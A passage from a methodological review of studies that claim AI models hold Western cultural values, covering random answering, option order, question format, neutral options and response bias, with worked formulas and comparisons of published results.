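The census questions also make an even split more likely than value questions would. "What is this person's sex?" has no answer when there is no person, so a 50–50 split is sensible. But training text and human feedback could easily push a model to one side on whether abortion is justifiable. The paper's second set of tests, on opinion surveys, is therefore more relevant here.

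### Why random answers can look like agreement

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a rival explanation for the reported resemblances, the coin-flip problem described earlier. Near-random answers look most like those of the most evenly divided population. This also happens with more than two options and with other measures of distance.

Take two invented countries and a question with four options. In country A the shares are 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. In country B they are 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. The total variation distance between a model's shares R and a country's shares C is

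TV = ½ Σ |R(i) − C(i)|.

A random answerer picks each option with probability 0.25. Its distance from country A is ½ (0.05 + 0.05 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10, and its distance from country B is ½ (0.45 + 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.22) = 0.45. The countries rank in the same order by Kullback–Leibler divergence, at 0.04 for A and 0.65 for B.

If a model gives the same answer every time, its distance from a country is one minus the share of people there who choose that answer. How evenly the remaining people are spread across the other options does not affect this distance.

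| Imaginary model | Distance from country A | Distance from country B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Always picks option 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Always picks option 4 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for the first pattern in two sets of real opinion data. One had about 1,500 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States. The other was the international set that Durmus and colleagues had used, with about 2,300 questions and answers from 60 national populations. In both sets, the models appeared more similar to populations whose answers were spread more evenly across the options. Every model they tested was more similar to a random answerer than to any of the human populations.

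This explains some puzzling results from an earlier study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that base models best matched Americans who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. In the survey data, these groups spread their answers across the options more evenly than other groups in the same category (political ideology, income or religion). Americans over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, spread their answers least evenly among the age and marital status groups.

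Before shuffling, Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models, which had used the most computing power in training, did not fit the pattern on the American survey. The researchers suggest that order and label preferences may have produced the apparent shift that earlier work had attributed to human feedback. They did not test OpenAI's models because of the cost, so there is no result for the GPT models that Atari, Tao and their colleagues found to be Western.

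### Does this explain the Western skew?

The explanation works only if models answer nearly at random and Western populations spread their answers most evenly across the options. The paper gives evidence that its own models, mainly the base ones, answer nearly at random. It gives no evidence that Western populations have the most even answers, because its text doesn't identify which countries do.

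In the survey figures already quoted, the Western country's answers are more evenly spread on one question and less evenly spread on another. Americans were much more evenly divided than Russians between a strong economy and a good democracy, so random answers would resemble the Americans' more closely. On whether a man is justified in beating his wife, 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of Tajikistanis gave the lowest of ten answers. However the remaining answers fall, Tajikistan's distribution is closer to an even split than New Zealand's. Random answers would therefore resemble Tajikistan's more closely, but GPT-3.5 gave the New Zealanders' answer. Two questions are too few to show which countries' answers are more even overall. That would take the same calculation over the whole survey, followed by a check on whether Western countries still match the models better than other countries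 with equally even answers.

Whether the explanation applies also depends on how a study reads the answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 survey studies of language models. A few of them, including the one by Durmus and colleagues, used answer probabilities, which show near-random answering directly as an even distribution. Repeated sampling, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues, would also show it.

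Tao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so a model with probabilities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24 would almost always return the first option. This makes the answers look less random, but it turns a slight preference, which could be for a letter, into a firm answer. Sampling answers instead can give very different results. Libovický had Mistral 7B reason before answering World Values Survey questions and measured the mean squared distance from Americans' average answers, with every scale rescaled to 0 to 1. The distance was 0.022 with sampled answers and 0.188 with the most likely ones. For comparison, the distance between Germans and Iranians was 0.069.

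Random answering explains fixed answers at the end of a scale least well. A random answerer averages 5.5 on the homosexuality question, while some models always answer 10. Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) also noticed in *The Generation Gap* that models' answers to the World Values Survey could lie far from those of every human age group they compared. They suspected that training on human preferences makes models' preferences more extreme, giving an extreme atheist as an example. If so, more of that training would move answers further from an even split.

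The possibility that models answer at random is therefore a serious objection to claims that a model is closest to a particular country, when those claims rest on similarity scores from base models. It is a much weaker objection to the finding that models share a lean toward self-expression on the cultural map. An artifact that pushes answers toward one end of the scale is more relevant to that finding.

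### Preferences for the first or last option on value questions

In written surveys, people tend to favor options near the top of the list (the primacy effect). When an interviewer reads the options aloud, they tend to favor the last ones (the recency effect). If models had the same biases, survey designers could at least predict them.

Tjuatja and colleagues tested the effect of option order with 271 pairs of questions from the American Trends Panel, each pair differing only in that order. Order was one of five response biases they studied, and no model matched the human pattern on all five. People with firm opinions are less affected by how a question is asked, but the models were no more likely to shift when their original answers were uncertain. Chat models with human-feedback training reacted less than base models to changes that bias people but more to typos, with effects 81% larger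 on average.

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* by Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) is the closest test to the studies that report a Western skew. They asked nine models 62 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and seven smaller open models. Each question was asked 25 times, in its original form and in several altered forms. In the reversed version, "1 = very important" moved from the top of the list to the bottom. Each number stayed with its text, so any change in the answers must come from the position of the options and not from their numbers.

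All nine models chose the same answer more often when it came last than when it came first. The smallest increase was 5%, and the largest, in Llama 3.1 8B, was more than twentyfold. The "don't know" option may explain part of that largest increase, because it came last in the original order and first in the reversed one. A model that favors the last option would often answer "don't know" in the original order, and Llama 3.1 8B's rate of missing answers was often above 30%.

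Larger models were generally more consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers in both orders on 69% of the questions and Llama 3.3 70B on 50%, while Llama 3.2 1B never did. Mistral 7B was an exception, at 68% despite its smaller size. Rupprecht and colleagues didn't compare the models with countries, so their results show that order affects answers to these questions, but not which populations the models would have resembled after correcting for order.

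*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model, Phi-3-mini, answered as members of different demographic groups. Reversing the options moved the average answer by about a fifth of the scale, or 1.8 points on a ten-point question, and the shift favored later options in every group. An artifact that large and consistent could greatly change a country's position on the map.

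A uniform preference for the first or last option would not push a model consistently toward the self-expression values associated with the West, because the self-expression answer's position varies between questions. Inglehart and Welzel's horizontal axis draws mainly on five of the map's ten questions: happiness, trust, petitions, homosexuality and aims for the country. In the version that Tao and colleagues used, the self-expression answer comes first on happiness, trust and petitions, and last on homosexuality. A model that always favored the last option would thus appear tolerant of homosexuality but also unhappy, distrustful and unwilling to sign petitions. Favoring the first option would have the opposite effect.

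A mixed preference, for "A" among letters and high numbers among digits, would be more of a problem. On the two questions with lettered answers, trust and petitions, "A" is the self-expression answer. A model with this preference would therefore give the Western-leaning answer on six of the eight map questions that ask for a single letter or number, all except happiness and the importance of God. Nobody has shown that the GPT models have this preference, and the way their answers change when a prompt names a country makes it unlikely to be the full explanation. But because every scale runs in one fixed direction, Tao and colleagues' data can't rule out that it contributes to the skew.

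### Order tests on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now two or more generations old. Option order has little effect on how the leading newer models answer exam questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options on law school admission questions did not significantly change the accuracy of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The leading models changed their answer on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions, while small models did so on 25% to 30%.

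The results are less reassuring for opinion questions, which have no right answer to keep a model's choice consistent. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update to them should improve, and showed all 496 pairs in both orders. The models had to reply with a letter, without reasoning first.

| Model | Pairs where swapping the options reversed the choice |
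|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.2% |

In two recent models, the order of the options decided nearly half of the choices, though this was a small research-sprint project and many of the pairs offered two attractive qualities. The overall ranking held up because Yazan counted a choice that reversed with the order as a tie, which pulls scores toward 50% but can't create a false winner. Averaged over the models, honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons and pride 9.7%.

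*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) helps to explain why shuffling the options changes a model's answers more on some questions than on others. Its experiments gave models such as Qwen3-8B sorting tasks with up to 20 options. The order mostly decided between the few options that the model already rated highest, and it changed the answer more often when the model was less certain. If value questions work the same way, shuffling will matter a lot when a model splits its probability between "agree" and "strongly agree", and little when it puts almost all its probability on one end of the scale. Correcting for order would then affect the distances between models more than which side of the scale they are on.

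The direction of the preference is no more predictable in recent models than in old ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in recent models, except in GPT-5 mini, which moved 15.8 percentage points toward the first option when it restated its view openly and 23.3 points toward the last one when it had to answer yes or no. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a GPT model chose the second of two options 61.8% of the time in one type of scenario and 49.9% in another, although the order was randomized in both. An artifact that changes direction with the task is unlikely to explain a skew that many models share.

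Reordering the options can also change many individual answers while barely changing the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the options on 1,402 ambiguous questions from a test of social bias. On 7.8% of them, whether the model answered or chose "unknown" depended only on the position of the options. Yet using one fixed order would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" by only 0.21 percentage points, because the changes went in both directions.

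Two studies reordered the answer options in questions about culture. *Whose Norms?* (2026) put the answer that follows a culture's norm once as option A and once as option B, and several models followed the norm at noticeably different rates. In *DiSCo* (2026), by contrast, the measures of cultural preference barely differed between four rotations of the options. Option order is therefore worth controlling for when comparing models, even though it doesn't overturn every result.

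The most direct evidence against random answering in a current model comes from *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). GPT-6 Sol answered policy questions in the roles of many different citizens, first with the options in their original order and then with a random order for each citizen. On the seven questions that could be compared directly, the average gap from the human answers was 31 percentage points in the original order and 33 after shuffling. On housing policy, 98.8% of the simulated citizens put dedicated housing supply among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of the human respondents. Random answers would have been far more evenly divided. GPT-6 Sol missed the human distribution because its opinions were much more uniform than people's, and shuffling the options did not change that.

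## Experiments that change the format of the question

Shuffling the options changes only their order. Researchers also decide how many options to offer, whether one is neutral, whether the model replies with a number or a phrase, and whether it explains itself first. Khan and colleagues varied all of these. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which were leading models in early 2025 but are now several generations old. In most of the tests, they set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs.

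### Reversed scales and written-out answers

For the first test, Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that Durmus and colleagues compiled. Each question had a four-point scale and human answers from the same 15 countries. Five of the countries were Western or rich (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan), and the other ten included Nigeria, Pakistan, Jordan and Mexico.

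They changed the format in two ways. First, they reversed the scale, so that "How important is religion in your life?" appeared once with 1 as "very important" and 4 as "not at all important", and once the other way round. The list began with 1 both times, so each answer changed both its position and its number. The test can therefore detect a preference for a position or a digit but can't distinguish between the two. Rupprecht and colleagues, by contrast, had kept each number with its text. Second, they required the model to reply with either the number of an option or its exact text.

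The researchers rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, so the four points became 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. They then calculated a weighted mean difference,

WMD = | w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂ |,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average answers in the two formats and w₁ and w₂ are each format's share of all the answers. As a benchmark they used 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human data. The format changes significantly affected all five models, and the effects often exceeded the benchmark.

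If both formats have equally many answers, each weight in the WMD formula is 0.5, so the result is half the ordinary difference between the averages. A model that averages 0.60 with one scale and 0.40 with the other has moved by 0.20, but its WMD is 0.10. On this reading, an effect above 0.114 means that the averages differ by more than 0.228. A model that moved only one step per question would have to move in the same direction on more than two-thirds of the questions to produce that difference. The comparison with countries would then understate the effect.

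Opposite movements also cancel out in the formula. A model that moved up one step on half of the questions and down one step on the other half would score zero. The effect size therefore measures net drift toward one end of the scale, which isn't always the Western end. A drift toward "very important" would make a model look less Western on a question about religion and possibly more Western on a question about free elections.

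The benchmark of 0.114, the typical distance between countries, is also easy to exceed on a single question. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, almost three times as large. A country's average can fall between steps, but a model that gives one answer must land on one. If the model is almost equally likely to answer "very important" or "rather important", a small change of format can move its answer a full step.

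### Cover letters in place of survey questions

Khan and colleagues also tested models' preferences without asking them about values. They started with 813 cover letters for technology jobs. For each of Hofstede's six dimensions, GPT-4o rewrote 100 letters in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models then rated the resulting 600 pairs.

The task varied in four ways. The models either compared the two letters directly or rated each one separately. The scale had four, five or six points. The prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant. The model gave either a rating alone or a rating with two or three sentences of reasoning.

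For comparisons of three versions, the effect size was the weighted standard deviation of their averages, √( Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)² ). An asterisk in the table marks effects with a p-value below 0.05.

| Dimension | Paired or single ratings | Scale length | Role | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
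| Long- or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Asking for reasons had the largest effects, on long-term orientation and indulgence. The role strongly affected three dimensions and had no significant effect on the other three. Scale length affected five dimensions, but only slightly. Power distance hardly changed, and ten of the 24 combinations showed no significant change.

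Some of the prompts also changed more than the format. The hiring manager worked for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", while the other two roles had no such employer. That phrase could favor a letter with a long-term outlook, and the role had its largest effect on long-term orientation. The prompt that asked for reasons told the model to give them before its rating, but the answer template listed the rating first, so some of the reasoning may have justified a rating the model had already given.

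The effect sizes for reasoning are hard to interpret. With equal groups on a scale from 0 to 1, the weighted mean difference can't exceed 0.5, but the table lists 0.770. Either the scale was wider (the researchers used −1 to 1 for the paired and single ratings) or the groups were unequal. With unequal groups, the formula can produce an effect where there is none. If 80% of the ratings came from one condition and both conditions averaged 0.5, the result would be 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. That might explain why an effect of 0.298 was not significant while one of 0.168 elsewhere was. The p-values are a safer guide because they come from reshuffling the ratings between conditions 10,000 times and counting how often an effect at least as large appears by chance.

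Libovický found that models' apparent similarity to people on World Values Survey questions also changed significantly depending on whether the models answered directly or reasoned first. He also found only a weak correlation between two common measures of that similarity, mean squared distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence. A researcher who changes both the prompt and the measure could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same model.

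The cover letters have no human benchmark, so they can't show whether a model is closer to Americans or Nigerians. They are mainly relevant to the claim that survey answers reflect values that also guide behavior. If a model's choice between two applicants depends on whether it has to give reasons, a single questionnaire probably won't predict that choice well.

### Predicting other values and imitating countries

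Two further tests are less relevant to the default skew. In one, Khan and colleagues tested whether a few cultural dimensions are enough to predict the rest. They had the models answer Hofstede's questions as people from 65 countries, with each model covering a fifth of the countries. They then grouped the countries by their scores on some of the dimensions and compared these groupings with the one based on all six. With only a few dimensions, the agreement was close to chance for both the models and the human data. This is a good reason not to call a model Western just because it scores high on individualism, but it doesn't show how the model answers when the prompt names no country.

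The other test measured how well models imitate people from the 15 countries on the 180 opinion questions. With one prompt, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between the human populations. A prompt improved by software reduced the ratio to 1.94.

This seems to conflict with the result of Tao and colleagues, who brought GPT-4o close to Jordan on the cultural map by naming the country. Part of the difference may come from the measure. The map condenses ten answers into two coordinates, so errors on separate questions can cancel out, while a distance over 180 questions counts every error. A model that imitates Nigerians badly may still have a stable skew of its own.

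### Adding or removing a neutral option

Khan and colleagues' most striking result came from adding a single option. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its method was to describe two states of the world and require the reply "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, so a constant preference for one letter would have produced a tie. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. For N lives in country X, they fitted the curve

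U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal. If both countries have the same slope a, it is

N_X / N_Y = exp( (b_Y − b_X) / a ).

A rate of ten to one therefore requires a gap between the two b values of about 2.3 times a. When a is small, meaning the model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives, a slight preference for one country over another produces a large exchange rate.

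Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o every pairing of the same 11 countries, in both directions and with one life on each side. The model chose "no preference", the midpoint of a five-point scale, in 100% of the comparisons. When given a four-point scale without that option, it ranked the countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking reflects how the researcher asks more than any stable preference.

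The result shows that a forced choice can create a hierarchy where the model would otherwise express none, but that hierarchy may still be meaningful. A consistent tie-break could matter when a system has to choose, and "no preference" may simply be the answer the model was trained to give about human lives. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so they did not repeat the original calculation.

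In a later experiment, *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between values such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in concrete dilemmas. When the abstract questions also offered "equal preference" and "depends", the models chose one of those in 48% to 100% of the comparisons. Rankings built from the remaining answers matched the forced choices in the dilemmas much better than rankings built from forced abstract choices did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The forced abstract choices had apparently mixed weak preferences with firm ones, which the added options helped to separate.

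When the dilemmas also offered the neutral answers, the correlation fell close to zero or below it for many models, because too few definite choices remained. A neutral option can remove most of the data along with the noise.

Letting a model decline to answer doesn't always change the result. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that, in tests of social bias, adding "skip" to "yes" and "no" rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than five percentage points. When the models answered "yes" or "no", their preferences closely resembled those they showed without the "skip" option.

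In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how models respond when they aren't told to choose an answer. They gave ten models from 2023 the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with four levels of agreement and no neutral answer. When the prompt listed the options but didn't instruct the model to pick one, three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. The model that answered most often, a version of Mistral 7B, still didn't choose an option for about a quarter of the propositions. In 95% of a sample of invalid replies, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63% it presented arguments for both sides.

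The researchers then pressed the models harder to answer, eventually claiming that the user would otherwise lose a job and a grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, whereas the GPT-4 models hardly ever complied. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering once the prompt mentioned these consequences. The wording of the demand therefore determines which models can be assigned a position at all, which matters for any ranking of models by how Western they are.

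The lack of a neutral answer explains little of the models' extreme tolerance on the cultural map. A model that leans neither way could answer 5 or 6 on the ten-point scale for homosexuality, but GPT-4o answered 10 in Nguyen and Ahmad's tests. A forced choice is more likely to affect responses to the trust question, which has only two answers, and to the many four-point questions in GlobalOpinionQA.

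### Letter probabilities and written answers

Some experiments keep the model's reply the same and change only how researchers read it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the model's most probable answer letter with the answer in the text it then wrote. They used 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys and six models, three Llama 2 Chat models and three from Mistral AI. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders and trained a classifier to identify the written answers.

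For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the two methods gave different answers in as many as 66.2% of cases. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the mismatch fell to 13.3%. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, since a model can assign a high probability to "C" and then write that it can't comment on a sensitive topic. But a considerable share did not involve refusals.

An example in the prompt could also change the result. When the researchers showed the format with a dummy question and "Answer: C", the 70-billion-parameter model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% with a strict instruction and no example.

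The written answers were more consistent across the ten orders in five of the six models. Some of that consistency may come from repeated refusals, which don't depend on the order of the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) later found that written answers were also more consistent under other changes to the prompt, except where the first letter agreed with the text.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used letter probabilities, so their results for chat models may exaggerate how random the written answers would be. Durmus and colleagues also used probabilities, so this problem affects the evidence for a Western skew too. The positions that Tao and colleagues calculated don't have this problem, because they come from generated text.

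Reading the text does not fully solve the problem, though. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on 206 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey: looking up the probability of the answer letter, calculating the probability of the whole answer ("A. Strongly agree"), and sampling ten written replies. It tested models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Falcon and BLOOMZ families.

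The results of all three methods changed when Shen and colleagues varied the style of the prompt or the order and labels of the options. Scoring the whole answer was generally the most stable method. Written replies were more stable than letter probabilities under order and label changes in the Llama and Qwen families, but they had no consistent advantage when the prompt style changed. Models also process "A" with and without a space before it as different tokens, and choosing the wrong version could change more than half of the answers.

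Larger models were more stable under every method. The models most affected by prompt style also tended to be most affected by order and labels, so a researcher can't fix an unstable model by controlling only one of these factors.

Shen and colleagues point out that a stable method can still be uninformative, as it would be if it always gave every option the same probability. They therefore also had the models rate actions in everyday scenarios, such as taking in elderly parents or finding them a nearby care home. The correlation between these ratings and the survey answers was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, even after averaging over the formats. The format clearly causes some of the instability in survey answers, but with that removed, the answers are still only weakly related to how the models judge actions.

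### Moving a long way without changing sides

A format change that shifts a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries seriously weakens any claim about which country the model is closest to. It refutes the claim that models share a Western skew only if the answers also cross the human average. Suppose the average country scores 0.40 on a scale where higher scores are more Western. A model that scores 0.85 in one format and 0.68 in another may have a new closest country, but both scores are on the Western side of the average. A model that shifts by the same 0.17, from 0.48 to 0.31, ends up on the non-Western side.

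Khan and colleagues measured how far answers moved, but not whether they crossed the average of the 15 countries. Their results are therefore strong evidence against precise positions on a map, but much weaker evidence against a common direction. They do not dismiss cultural alignment evaluations, writing that "our work should not be understood as showing that they are fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, so that they cannot choose a format after seeing its results.

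Two models moved a long way on the Political Compass when the question was reworded, but both stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording. Röttger and colleagues asked for opinions in ten slightly different ways, for example by replacing "opinion" with "view", and tested the two models that gave the most valid answers. On the test's economic and social axes, Mistral 7B moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), and GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Both distances were about three units, larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020.

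Individual answers were less stable than the quadrant. Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". When the researchers removed the options and asked for free text, both models switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on about a third of the propositions. The stable quadrant is therefore evidence of a stable direction only within the multiple-choice format, and a political quadrant is different from a Western position on the cultural map.

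Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found much more stability. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations. They tested GPT-4o and open models of 34 billion parameters or more, along with some smaller ones. The large models gave similar answers across paraphrases and related questions, and were at least as consistent as the 165 people in the study. They were also fairly consistent across translations and between multiple-choice and free-text answers.

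However, the comparison with people favors the models, because Moore and colleagues used the models' answer probabilities but had only single choices from the human participants. A person who changes from "yes" to "no" counts as completely inconsistent between those two answers. A model whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.6 to 0.4 has also changed its preferred answer, but it receives only a small fraction of that penalty. Near-random answering also scores well on this measure, since a model that always splits its probability evenly is perfectly consistent. This may be part of the reason base models scored as more consistent than chat models.

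Model size explains some of the disagreement between Moore and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues, whose two models were Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. It can't explain the disagreement between Moore and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, who found large shifts in GPT-4o and a 405-billion-parameter Llama. Those two teams' questions differed more than the size of their models. Most of Moore and colleagues' questions offered a choice between supporting and opposing something, while Khan and colleagues used four-point scales. A model that moves from "very important" to "rather important" has shifted by a third of such a scale without changing sides. Both teams could be right if large models often change how strongly they answer but less often change sides.

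How often models change sides also depends on the topic. On a scale where 0 is complete consistency and 0.46 is the maximum inconsistency for a yes/no choice, Llama 3 70B scored about 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. If the same holds for international value surveys, a model's answers on gender equality may be consistent enough to support a claim about which way it leans, but its answers on euthanasia may not be.

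## Separating response bias from content with reversed items

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. If every "agree" on a questionnaire counts as a sign of anxiety, people with a strong agreement bias will look anxious. The usual remedy is to reverse some of the statements. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreeing indicates more anxiety, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing indicates less. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone with a strong agreement bias agrees with both.

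Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this logic to 56 instruction-tuned models. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models queried in April and May 2026, including three versions of GPT-5.4, three Claude models and Grok 4.2. The models took 29 psychological tests, five of personality and 24 of risk-taking. None of the tests measures cultural values, although the paper's introduction lists Western-centered values among the traits that researchers have attributed to models based on human questionnaires.

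### Splitting an answer in two

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer x as the sum of a few parts:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the trait, the respondent's real position. The response bias b is a pull toward one end of the scale whatever the question asks, and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one, so reversing an item flips the trait's contribution and leaves the bias alone. Over many items the noise roughly averages out, which leaves

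forward mean = θ + b

reversed mean = 2m − θ + b.

If a model has a trait of 3.2 and a bias of 0.8 on a five-point scale, its forward mean is 3.2 + 0.8 = 4.0 and its reversed mean is 6 − 3.2 + 0.8 = 3.6. Adding half the difference between the two means to the scale's midpoint of 3 gives the trait, 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. Subtracting the midpoint from half their sum gives the bias, 3.8 − 3 = 0.8.

A test with only forward items would give a score of 4.0. A test with only reversed items would give 2.4, because researchers flip reversed answers before averaging (6 − 3.6). The same model would look high on one test and low on the other, although its real position is close to the middle.

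Adding the bias to the real position doesn't work near the ends of a scale. Suppose a model's real position on a ten-point scale is 9.5 and its bias is +2. Its forward answer is capped at 10, and its reversed answer is 11 − 9.5 + 2 = 3.5. The formulas then estimate its position as 8.75 and its bias as 1.25, both too low. This matters for value surveys, where some models answer 10 every time.

The same equations show what to expect from a whole group of models. The constant 2m has no effect on a covariance, so

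Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = −Var(θ) + Cov(θ, b) − Cov(b, θ) + Var(b) = Var(b) − Var(θ).

The two middle terms cancel. The covariance is negative if models differ mainly in the trait, since those with high forward means have low reversed means, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, since both means rise and fall together. If trait and bias are uncorrelated, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two means.

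### Models differ mostly in bias

For personality, Meyer and colleagues used a 300-item questionnaire in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reversed. They asked every question in a fresh conversation, took the model's most likely answer, and compared its answers with those of 20,993 people.

| Trait | Correlation of forward and reversed means, 56 models | Same correlation, people |
|---|---|---|
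| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

These correlations imply that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Without those five, the correlations fall to between +0.55 and +0.74, which still implies that bias accounts for roughly 78% to 87% of the variation between models.

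Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the relationship was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. On an index of absolute bias across 14 of the tests, they averaged 0.23, against 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average human respondent. The human figure somewhat understates individual bias, because when thousands of responses are averaged, leanings toward "yes" and "no" cancel out.

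A bias share is also a ratio, so it can be high either because the models are strongly biased or because they hardly differ in the trait. Developers train most chat models on similar text to be similarly helpful, so small trait differences would not be surprising. Even a modest bias could then account for most of the variation between models. Meyer and colleagues treat the results for proprietary models as descriptive because there are only ten of them.

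### Why consistent answers can mislead

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by showing that a respondent's answers to its items are consistent, but this proves little if the respondent is biased. Once the reversed answers are flipped, two items with the same keying have a covariance of Var(θ) + Var(b), because the trait θ and the bias b each shift both answers in the same direction. Two items with opposite keying have a covariance of Var(θ) − Var(b). In a test with only forward items, every pair has the same keying, so bias makes the answers look more consistent. In a balanced test, about half the pairs have opposite keying, so the bias largely cancels.

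Meyer and colleagues define a test's response orthogonality as the proportion of items on which trait and bias pull in opposite directions. Across the 29 tests, its correlation with apparent consistency was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. On tests with few or no reversed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha, a standard reliability score with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider very good. On balanced tests it fell below zero, to as low as −0.52.

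The pattern held in ten combinations of prompt and readout, including written answers and answer probabilities, and in both small and large models. Negated wording doesn't explain the personality results either, because dropping the reversed items that contain the word "not" hardly changed the correlations.

One of the variations reversed the order of the options on every item, which made little difference. Reversing every item can't separate the trait from response bias, because the items still all point the same way. Reversing the scale on only half the items might separate them. Meyer and colleagues suggest this as an alternative that takes less work than writing new questions, but they have not tested it.

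### What a high bias share says about a shared skew

The 81% to 90% figure describes differences between models, not any displacement they all share. For example, three models could have the same real position of 4 on a five-point scale and biases of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Their forward means would be 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, and their reversed means would be 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The correlation between forward and reversed means would be +1 and the bias share would be 100%, even though the real position of all three models is a full point above the midpoint.

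The covariance also fails to detect a bias that all models share equally. If every model had a bias of exactly +0.8 and they differed a little in the trait, the bias share would be zero, but every score from a forward-only test would be 0.8 too high. This kind of artifact could produce a shared Western skew.

The separate estimates of trait and bias for each model are more useful here, and two findings from them are relevant to the skew. First, after Meyer and colleagues removed the bias, the models clustered near the midpoint of each personality trait. If the same happened on value surveys, correcting for bias would move the models toward the middle of every scale, and the remaining skew would depend on where human averages lie. This possibility challenges the evidence for a Western skew more seriously than the bias share does.

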